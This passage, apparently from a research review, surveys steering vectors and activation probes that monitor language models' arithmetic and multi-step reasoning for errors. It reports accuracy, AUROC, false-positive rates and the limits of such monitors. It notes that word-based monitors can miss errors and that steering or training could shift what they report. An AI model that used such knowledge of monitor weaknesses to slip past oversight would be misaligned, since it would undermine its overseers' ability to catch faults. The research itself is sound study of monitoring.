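There seems to be no equivalent test for multi-step reasoning, but several results support the same conclusion. If a trained vector improves reasoning at many layers, its success at one layer does not show that reasoning is located there. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also reports that an early vector's effect, by the time it reaches later layers, is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers, so the vectors do not all seem to work by changing the model's activations in the same direction. In the number puzzle, Nwadike and colleagues found that steering the attention heads that best separated correct from incorrect solutions did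 not consistently help, and neither did steering random heads.

The words a vector promotes are also a poor guide to how well it steers a model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes vectors taken from a base model that make its reasoning-trained version backtrack, although they do not promote words such as "wait". Vectors from later layers did promote such words but were less effective for steering.

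Knowing the location was more helpful for single sums, because Du's team edited the neurons they had identified by patching. But they did not try to produce the same digits by editing other parts of the model, so their success does not show that these neurons were the best place to intervene. Knowing the location is also more directly useful for pruning, where an engineer only needs to know which parts the model can do without.

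### What a monitor could read

Even if the 28 neurons in Llama are inactive, a monitor cannot conclude that the model is not adding, because the model still gets about a quarter of sums right without them. If a few neurons did all of a model's adding, that conclusion would hold, and monitoring its sums would be simple. For 18 + 4, a monitor could compare the positions on the circles with the number the model writes. If the positions matched 22 but the model wrote 23, the addition would have worked and a later step would have failed. If the positions matched 23, the addition itself would have gone wrong.

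When many neurons share an ability, a probe can still read them all at once with little compute, but it is harder to know what the probe has learned. Researchers can test one neuron in a small group and work out its role, but a probe trained on thousands of activations will use anything that predicts its labels, including the difficulty of the problem or the length of the solution.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, built something close to the simple monitor, using probes instead of selected neurons. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and read its residual stream at the equals sign, just before it answered. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers, on a dataset where half the model's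 answers were wrong. Comparing the two predictions distinguished right answers from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy, as did a single probe trained to detect errors directly.

A probe might calculate the sum itself from the two numbers in the model's state. The researchers think this is unlikely, because they could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 but could not read the result reliably until much later layers. They suggest the later state contains a partial, noisy version of the right answer, which the model sometimes fails to use.

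The researchers then applied the probes to GSM8K problems that need only addition, with every step written as an equation. Probes trained on bare sums still judged about 85% of these steps correctly, which suggests that the model represents sums in a similar way in both settings. When a probe flagged a step, the researchers told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked the model to redo it. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps and left all the right ones unchanged, so finding an error was much easier than getting the model to fix it.

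Accuracy on a balanced dataset also makes a monitor look more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong and the monitor classifies 90% of both wrong and right steps correctly. It would flag 45 wrong steps and 95 right ones, so about two-thirds of the steps it flagged would be right.

A program could check equations such as 123 + 456 = 579 perfectly from the text alone. Reading activations would be more useful for catching errors that a calculator cannot, such as adding 35 in the chocolate problem instead of subtracting it.

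### Predicting failure and finding its cause

Probes for whole solutions usually learn from answers, because answers are easier to label than decisions. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), for example, split solutions into chunks, used a Gemini model to judge any answer in a chunk, and trained a small network to predict that judgment from the last layer's state. A chunk in which the reasoning model only decides to subtract gets no label because it contains no answer.

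Mathematics also seems to be a difficult case. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes read the model's state before it started to answer. The probes predicted success better than chance on trivia questions, but did worse on mathematical reasoning.

A probe is useful for monitoring only if it provides information that the text does not. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. The probe used the model's hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, in cases where the model had not yet given an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier that used the words. But a language model trained on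 the same text did better than these simple text classifiers, and the hidden states had no clear advantage over it. The estimates are also imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

The gap was smaller on hard mathematics problems. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on complete solutions by Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Combining the two worked better than the text features alone, so the probe captured some additional information, but an engineer could get most of the warning from the text of the solution.

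This overlap is a problem if the monitor tracks the words used in reasoning. Rai and Yao's "reasoning neurons" were almost as active when Llama 2 wrote that 16 − 3 = Dylan, so a monitor based on them would have missed the error. Many sparse autoencoder features would instead falsely detect reasoning in ordinary text with a few suitable words added. Steering or further training could also change how often a model writes "wait", which might change the monitor's output even if the reasoning was no better or worse.

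To find out what kinds of failure their probe could detect, Subhnil and colleagues had the models continue each wrong solution several times from many different points. This let them sort the failures into three types:

- Out of reach: the model almost never reached the right answer, even from the beginning.
- Lost at one step: the model could still reach the right answer up to a certain step, but almost never afterwards.
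- Near miss: the model could still reach the right answer near the end, but happened not to.

In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions lost at one step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the near misses. So it was worst at detecting the failures where a timely warning would help most. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer. The model's state still contains some of the information needed to detect these failures, since a second probe, trained on how often the continuations succeeded, tended to rate the lost solutions below the near misses.

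The probes also had trouble finding the step where a solution was lost. The median position of that step was 70% to 75% of the way through, so the researchers compared the probes with a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the solution's length. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The average of several probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two versions.

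These results may underestimate how much information the activations contain. The researchers identified the critical steps from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point they tested, so some of the labels are probably wrong. They also read the model's state slightly too early in some steps. More continuations per step would show whether the probes or the labels were wrong, but generating them would take more compute, and saving that compute is the main reason to use a probe.
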